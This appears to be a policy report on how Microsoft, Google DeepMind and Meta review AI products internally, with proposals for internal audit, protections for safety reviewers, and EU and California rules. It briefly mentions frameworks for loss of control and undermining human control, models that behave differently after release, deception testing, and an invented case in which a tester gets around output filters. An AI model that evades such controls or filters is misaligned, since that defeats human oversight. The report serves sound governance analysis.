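Microsoft's oldest body for internal AI oversight is the advisory Aether Committee, whose name stands for AI and ethics in engineering and research. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher, founded it in 2016 with experts from research, engineering, law and policy. In 2017, one of its working groups proposed criteria for "sensitive uses" of AI. According to *Aether Committee* on Horvitz's website, a product qualifies if it has a significant chance of injuring someone, damaging their legal position or life opportunities, or restricting their human rights.

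At first Aether ran the reviews of these products itself. Its reviewers compared each case with earlier decisions and wrote guidance for the product team. Difficult cases went to the full committee, and Aether took those that raised new questions to Microsoft's senior leaders, often with several options and their trade-offs.

In 2019 Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI, which took over the reviews and wrote the Responsible AI Standard, the rules that product teams must follow. The office also defines "restricted uses", which carry specific limits on development or deployment, according to Microsoft's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Aether concentrated on advice about new problems. It organises studies in which groups of experts from across the company spend weeks or months on one emerging technology. One of these groups gave product teams guidance on GPT-4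 months before its general release.

Aether's reporting line is less clear. Microsoft has described it as an adviser to senior leadership, but UC Today reports that it answers to the Office of Responsible AI. If Aether reaches executives only through that office, its members may find it harder to challenge the office's rules.

According to Eric Horvitz's website, sensitive-use reviews have led Microsoft to turn down some customers' projects and limit others. This suggests that the company has sometimes given up business because of the reviews, but it is weak evidence of how often they matter, since Horvitz chairs Aether and gives no count. It is probably much easier to persuade Microsoft to give up one customer than to delay a flagship product.

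### Microsoft's system in 2026

The Office of Responsible AI has handled more than 1,900 sensitive-use cases since 2019, including over 450 in the year to June 2026. "Champions" in the product groups help their colleagues apply the Standard. The Responsible AI Council, a group of corporate vice presidents led by Smith and Kevin Scott, is above them. Scott is chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI, so he helps oversee the risks of a technology he is also responsible for advancing. The board follows the programme through one of its committees.

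Microsoft has also changed how it sorts products by risk. Staff answer a few factual questions, and an automated system uses the answers to determine which requirements apply. This saves reviewers time, but product staff could slant their answers to avoid scrutiny, as some loan officers did with borrowers' ratings. Microsoft has added quality checks, which should help if the checkers can recognise a misleading answer.

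The review totals only count cases reviewed, so they would be the same whether reviewers approved all 450 sensitive cases unchanged or stopped 100 of them. A count of the products that Microsoft delayed, altered or abandoned after review would be much more informative.

Microsoft has stricter rules for its most advanced models, set out in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). The framework covers five dangerous capabilities, including helping with weapons and undermining human control. Staff look for early signs of these capabilities during training, before deployment and at least every six months. If they rate a model high or critical, Microsoft must add safeguards until the rating falls to medium or low.

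Staff then write a recommendation arguing that the safeguards are adequate and the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. As at OpenAI, the reviewers advise and executives make the final decision, in this case those responsible for AI governance or their delegates. The framework is also subject to internal audit. Schuett found in 2022 that all the big technology companies seemed to have internal auditors, although none appeared to use the three lines model.

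Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk. Unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic rules, this promise has no exception for careless rivals, although Microsoft's assessors consider how much danger a model adds to what is already available. The company is still working out how to test for loss of control and harmful manipulation. It has not set risk thresholds for either, so an adviser who is worried about them cannot yet cite a written limit.

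### The ethics and society team

Microsoft once had a separate ethics and society team, which helped designers turn the company's AI principles into product features. The team had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven. Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had closed the team during a round of layoffs.

Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting about that reorganisation. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly, which is the reason critics give for the dispersal. He also gave the official reason, that the work would move into the product teams.

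Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. But the new staff may not have done the same job as the ethics and society team, which had warned that an image generator could harm artists by imitating their work and had suggested blocking the names of living artists. Platformer reported that Microsoft had adopted none of the team's proposals when it released the tool in the first test countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the concerns.

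### GPT-4 in India

The Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft shared with OpenAI, had a more definite place in the release process than Aether. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021. If a model crossed agreed capability thresholds, the board was supposed to review it before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a model reviewed this way.

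In June 2024, The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board reviewed it, based on an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model. After the article was published, it acknowledged that small tests had included results from an early version and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

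OpenAI's directors did not learn of the test from Sam Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about the company. Altman had told them that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. The directors needed accurate information about the joint board's decisions to enforce them.

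It is uncertain what individual users in India saw. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models there since late 2020, so not every complaint from India concerns GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently encountered the chatbot months before it became notorious for declaring its love to a New York Times columnist.

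The India test caused no publicly known serious harm, but it shows how an approval rule can fail without anyone overruling the reviewers. The Bing team may have thought a small test did not count as a release, or it may not have wanted to wait. An internet company can send a new model to thousands of people by changing a setting, so a review board needs some control over who can change that setting. Microsoft's 2026 framework does not mention the joint board.

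### Google DeepMind's councils

Google has given its central reviewers more formal power over its most advanced models. Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, has a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews research and models against the company's AI principles. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very capable systems.

The laboratory's technical reports on its Gemini models describe some of the evidence behind the councils' reviews. This includes "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the development team runs using questions the developers have not seen. The group gives developers only general findings, which makes it harder for them to train a model to pass the tests without making it safer.

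Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm. Under the February 2025 version, a model that reaches one of these levels cannot go on general release until the appropriate governance body finds the safety case adequate. In September 2025, a revision extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. This should catch some dangers that a review before public release would miss.

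The governance body has a veto on paper, but its independence is more doubtful. In April 2025 both chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council worked for the laboratory whose models they reviewed. Lila Ibrahim was its chief operating officer, and Helen King led its responsibility work. They probably knew the models well, but they would have found it awkward to refuse a launch that the chief executive badly wanted.

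An earlier dispute at Google shows how little power some of its reviewers had. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two of them had tried to stop the release of Bard, the company's first public rival to ChatGPT, because they thought it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, removed the recommendation against release from their document. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. She also said the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment.

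If so, Google had asked the reviewers to list dangers but not to judge whether they were acceptable. Even Britain's purely advisory nuclear safety committees can recommend that an operator reject a proposal.

In January 2024 Wired reported that Google had split up the Responsible Innovation team and moved most of it to trust and safety, a central department that deals with harmful content and misuse across many products. That April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the responsible-AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to the people building the models. Other responsibility teams joined trust and safety.

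Between these two moves, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after it produced images such as racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. Users found the fault within weeks of the feature's launch. Pichai promised better testing and launch procedures. The January reorganisation was probably too recent to have caused the failure, which suggests that Google had missed an obvious problem in its earlier reviews.

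### Meta's dispersed team and automated reviews

In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team. Most members joined the group building generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe AI development and the staff would still support responsible-AI work across the company.

The old team may not have been very powerful. Business Insider had reported earlier that year that it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before its projects could go ahead. Members who joined the product group may have found it easier to get changes made, but they now worked in the part of Meta under the most pressure to catch up with OpenAI.

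A larger change affected the reviews Meta carries out before it updates Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Until 2025, human reviewers had to approve most changes that might affect privacy or cause social harm. In May of that year NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met them. Human review would remain available but no longer be the default.

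Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still use human experts for novel and complex issues. According to NPR's documents, the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta does not judge them mainly on privacy. He said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

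Having people approve a policy does not guarantee a good decision. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal standards for its chatbots allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

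Meta has a separate procedure for catastrophic risks. Under the Frontier AI Framework it published in February 2025, senior decision-makers review assessments of whether a model could help someone carry out a major cyberattack or make chemical or biological weapons. Meta promised not to release a model it rated high risk, and to stop developing one it rated critical, until it had reduced the risk. As at Microsoft, the company's own leaders judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

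### Closer influence or weaker scrutiny

Companies say they disperse central teams so that safety staff can influence products earlier, which is also the main argument for OpenAI's 2026 merger of safety and research. Critics say dispersal makes safety staff easier to ignore. Both can happen, because a specialist in a product team may fix many small problems but keep quiet about one that would delay the launch.

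The details of each move give some indication of which effect is stronger. Closer influence is more likely if the company keeps the same number of specialists, lets someone outside the product group decide their pay, and preserves a central review that the product group cannot skip. Microsoft kept its central reviews but laid off the remaining members of a team that had worked with designers. Google kept a central department and councils. Meta's 2025 plan looks most like weaker scrutiny, because it removed the need for a person outside the product team to approve most changes.

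Even so, Meta's plan could improve safety if it gave reviewers more time for dangerous cases. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year, 20 of them seriously harmful, and hurried reviewers examine them all but catch only ten of the harmful ones. The company then automates 900 reviews, which gives human reviewers ten times as long for each remaining case. If its questionnaire sends them 15 of the 20 harmful changes and they catch 80% of those, they stop 12. If it sends them only ten, they stop eight, which is worse than before unless the automated checks catch at least two of the rest.

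The benefit also depends on keeping the reviewers. If the company cuts their number by 90%, those who remain have no more time per case than before and catch only seven or eight of the 15. Business Insider reported in October 2025 that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as automated checks replaced manual reviews, so Meta used at least part of the time saved to reduce staff.

There is little public evidence about the results at any of the three companies. Google and Meta took part in METR's early 2026 assessment of four AI developers, but METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. Meta told NPR that it audits automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. If Meta also had independent reviewers check a random sample of those projects and published how many serious risks the system had missed, outsiders could judge the change much better. Microsoft could do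 the same with products that its questionnaire places in the lower risk levels.

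## Proposals and rules for AI developers: internal audit and assigned responsibilities

A company that reviews thousands of AI products also needs to know whether its reviews work. Most listed companies assign this task to internal auditors, who form the third line in the three lines model and report to the board.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that the companies building the most advanced AI need internal auditors. Based on public documents, none of them seemed to have any.

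### What auditors could find

Developers' tests for dangerous capabilities can give misleading results. The company may not have thought to test for a particular capability, or the model may behave differently once the public uses it. The people who build a model also often run the tests during training, and they have a reason to play down worrying results. Schuett suggests that auditors check how the company chooses its tests and challenge biased readings of the results. Auditors could also attend meetings and interview staff to learn whether people follow the company's safety framework in practice. Promises to pause are an obvious thing to audit, because a pause costs so much that the people involved will want to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

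Auditors would also give directors a second source of information about risks. Non-executive directors work part-time and learn about risks mainly from the executives they supervise. A chief risk officer can tell them how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit can tell them how far to trust that estimate. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, with its broad remit, would probably benefit from this second source.

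Schuett also thinks employees could take their concerns to internal auditors, although hearing them is not a typical part of an auditor's job. Auditors do not answer to management, and because they work for the company, an employee who confides in them is not leaking secrets. Two of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say they lost their jobs partly over what they had told outside organisations, and telling an internal auditor might have been safer.

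Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to better financial results, stronger controls and better fraud prevention. As with banks' risk officers, these links may not be causal, since well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. BP's experience is also discouraging, because its internal auditors reported serious weaknesses a year before the Texas City explosion but could not make executives act.

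### Friction, capture and skill

Schuett concedes that internal audit would slow developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods. Fixing them and repeating the assessment might have taken weeks or months more. He argues that delays can also benefit the developer, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example supports caution more than internal audit, because auditors who study risk management would not necessarily have caught Bard's mistakes.

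Senior managers can also find informal ways to influence auditors, even when those auditors are formally independent. Schuett therefore proposes adding outside checks, such as external auditors and independent red teams. But outsiders can come under pressure too, as METR acknowledged after its pilot at four developers.

The most practical difficulty may be finding qualified people. Internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, and few also understand advanced AI. An auditor who cannot judge a test's quality can do little more than confirm that someone ran it. Schuett recommends training auditors in AI and training AI governance experts in auditing.

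### Four choices

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines the decisions a developer would have to make about what to audit, who should do it, how often, and what the auditors may see.

Auditors can examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as monitoring and security), or how the company makes decisions. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they need scarce experts and their findings soon go out of date. Audits of governance are cheaper and stay relevant for longer, but they can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, for example, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures but left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

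Auditors employed by the company know it well and can examine confidential information without sharing it outside the company, but the public may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start sooner and may look more independent, but it may know less about the technology and hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is a head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. A new AI company does not need to build a full team at once. The British bank Monzo, for example, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and did most of it in-house by 2024.

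Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three releases would pass between annual audits. An unscheduled review of one urgent problem takes six to eight weeks, which is up to half the gap between releases. More frequent audits would catch problems sooner but take up more of the time of the safety staff who answer the auditors' questions. Automated checks can run continuously with less disruption, although someone has to check that they work.

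Auditors need interviews and incident records to learn whether people follow a rule, because policies and organisation charts show only that the rule exists. At Boeing, for instance, the expert panel learned from employees that some new reporting lines were mostly not used in practice.

The most sensitive evidence is technical, especially a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who stole them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues suggest letting auditors examine such material for a limited time on computers that prevent copying. OpenAI has given Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, limited access to the hidden reasoning of two models. If a company refuses the access an audit needs, the auditors should say they can offer only limited assurance.

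### An audit of a launch decision

The details of this case are invented, but the stages and most of the tests come from Gomez and colleagues. A developer sells a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The developer's head of audit lists the company's main risks, including a catastrophic cyberattack by criminals using the model. She works out how this might happen and where the company could prevent it: pre-release tests, filters on the model's answers, user monitoring, incident response, and the launch decision.

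She adds a review of the launch decision to the annual audit plan, along with the number of days the review will take and the records her team will need. The board approves the plan, which makes it harder for an executive to keep the auditors away from an awkward subject.

The auditors first ask whether the launch procedure is well designed, for example whether it ensures that the executives see every unresolved safety concern. They then check whether people followed it by comparing the test results with the company's own limits, reading the minutes of the launch meeting, interviewing the staff involved, and confirming that the company released the same version of the model it had tested. They also look for any earlier launch that the safety framework stopped or changed. If there are none, teams may be fixing problems before they reach the executives, or the framework may be a formality.

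Suppose the auditors discover that a tester found a way around the filters two days before launch, that his report never reached the executives, and that engineers changed the model after its last full test. In their audit report, the auditors rate these failures as serious, describe the harm they could cause, and recommend that no launch go ahead without a list of open concerns and a test of the final version. Management writes a response, names someone to make the changes and sets a deadline. The board receives the report, and the auditors later ask for evidence that the changes were made.

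By then, customers may have been using the model for months. The audit will mostly improve later launches, unless the board is alarmed enough to withdraw the current model. The audit gives the board independent evidence and makes management answer for the failures, but the auditors themselves cannot stop a launch. The Navy's SUBSAFE programme combines audits with that power.

### Protecting the reviewers' jobs

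*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes that AI labs protect their safety reviewers from the chief executive, as American law protects the leaders of independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve from the president. The Federal Reserve's leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. The Federal Reserve also funds itself with interest from government securities, so it does not have to ask Congress for money.

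Caputo uses OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as an example. He proposes that the board ratify the group's members and protect them from removal. The members would report directly to the board, and a separate fund that did not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work. When he wrote, OpenAI's leadership chose the members after consulting the board, and management still appoints them.

Under Caputo's proposal, executives would still make the decisions and the board could overrule them. Reviewers would not have a veto. The protections are meant to make reviewers more willing to give unwelcome advice and to ensure that the board hears it.

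Job protections might help embedded teams more than central ones. In the invented comparison of review designs, the independent adviser reported nearly every problem it saw, while the embedded team reported only half. If job protections raised the embedded team's reporting rate to 90%, it would prevent about 6.5 harms out of ten instead of 3.6, and would do better than the independent body with a veto. This assumes that colleagues would still confide in the team and that managers would still listen to it.

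The members of OpenAI's advisory group are leaders from across the company, so protecting their seats would not be enough if they could still lose their main jobs. Even under a rule that allows dismissal only for cause, people could disagree about whether a given reason qualifies. OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The rule would protect researchers better if the board, rather than their managers, decided whether such a reason justified dismissal.

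Caputo accepts that independent reviewers would create friction and use resources that could otherwise help to deliver the benefits of AI. The field also moves so fast that a reviewer's expertise could be out of date well before a 14-year term ended. A fixed term of a few years might provide most of the benefit.

He also doubts that internal protections would suffice without outside regulation, partly because of the failed attempt by OpenAI's directors to remove Sam Altman.

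### What developers promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares what 12 companies promise in their safety frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored each company on 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores run from 0%, for no mention of a practice, to 100%. The median score for governance was 20%. The table shows the results for the five AI developers discussed in earlier sections.

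| Developer | Governance overall | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |

A company that matched the best framework on every governance criterion would score 75%. The gap between this kind of best-of-each score and the median was larger for governance than for any other part of the evaluation. This suggests that developers could improve a good deal by copying each other, without waiting for new research.

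The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in 2025, it replaced the names of its safety councils with "appropriate governance function". Its score for advisory bodies fell, but the new wording does not show that the councils had lost any power. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

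The scores also don't measure how well a safety body works. OpenAI received 90% for having an advisory committee, because its framework describes the Safety Advisory Group's duties in detail. It received only 50% for challenge to management, partly because executives can decide without the group. Neither score measures how often the group objects or whether anyone acts on its objections.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and they publish their reasons so that readers can disagree. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates that came second on governance with 38%. Anthropic's scores are for the policy it replaced in February 2026.

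None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, though Anthropic has since given METR more freedom to publish.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which covers large-scale harms. Companies can comply by following a Code of Practice, and the European Commission describes its safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says that companies may choose another way to comply and that the Commission could begin enforcement from 2 August 2026.

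The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) divides responsibility for systemic risk into oversight (supervising the whole process), ownership (managing the risk), support (helping and monitoring the people who manage it) and assurance (checking that the process is adequate). This is close to the three lines model with a board above it.

Gomez and colleagues explain that a company following the Code must document who assesses its risk management and report the assessment's results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can choose employees or outsiders to do the assessment. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, also has sections on giving people adequate resources and promoting a healthy risk culture.

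Listing each person's duties can expose conflicts of interest. At OpenAI, for example, a director who saw the duties of the vice president of research and safety listed separately could ask who monitors the risks that the vice president's research teams create. But assigning someone to check a risk does not give that person the power to stop a launch.

California relies more on disclosure. Its SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they manage risks from models they use internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer might therefore be fined for skipping an annual internal audit it had promised, but would face less risk of a fine if it had never promised one. This could encourage vague promises, unless investors,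 customers or journalists notice what is missing.

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. In Stelling and colleagues' evaluation, only OpenAI scored above 25% for a board risk committee, and OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia all scored zero for internal audit. If the companies follow the accord, most of them will therefore have to create new oversight arrangements or at least describe the ones they already have.

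The value of outside audits will depend largely on what the auditors may examine. Under the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, outside reviewers checked whether the company had followed its procedures, but not whether the results were sound. An auditor with the same instructions could confirm that executives had held a launch meeting and kept minutes, even if their decision was reckless.
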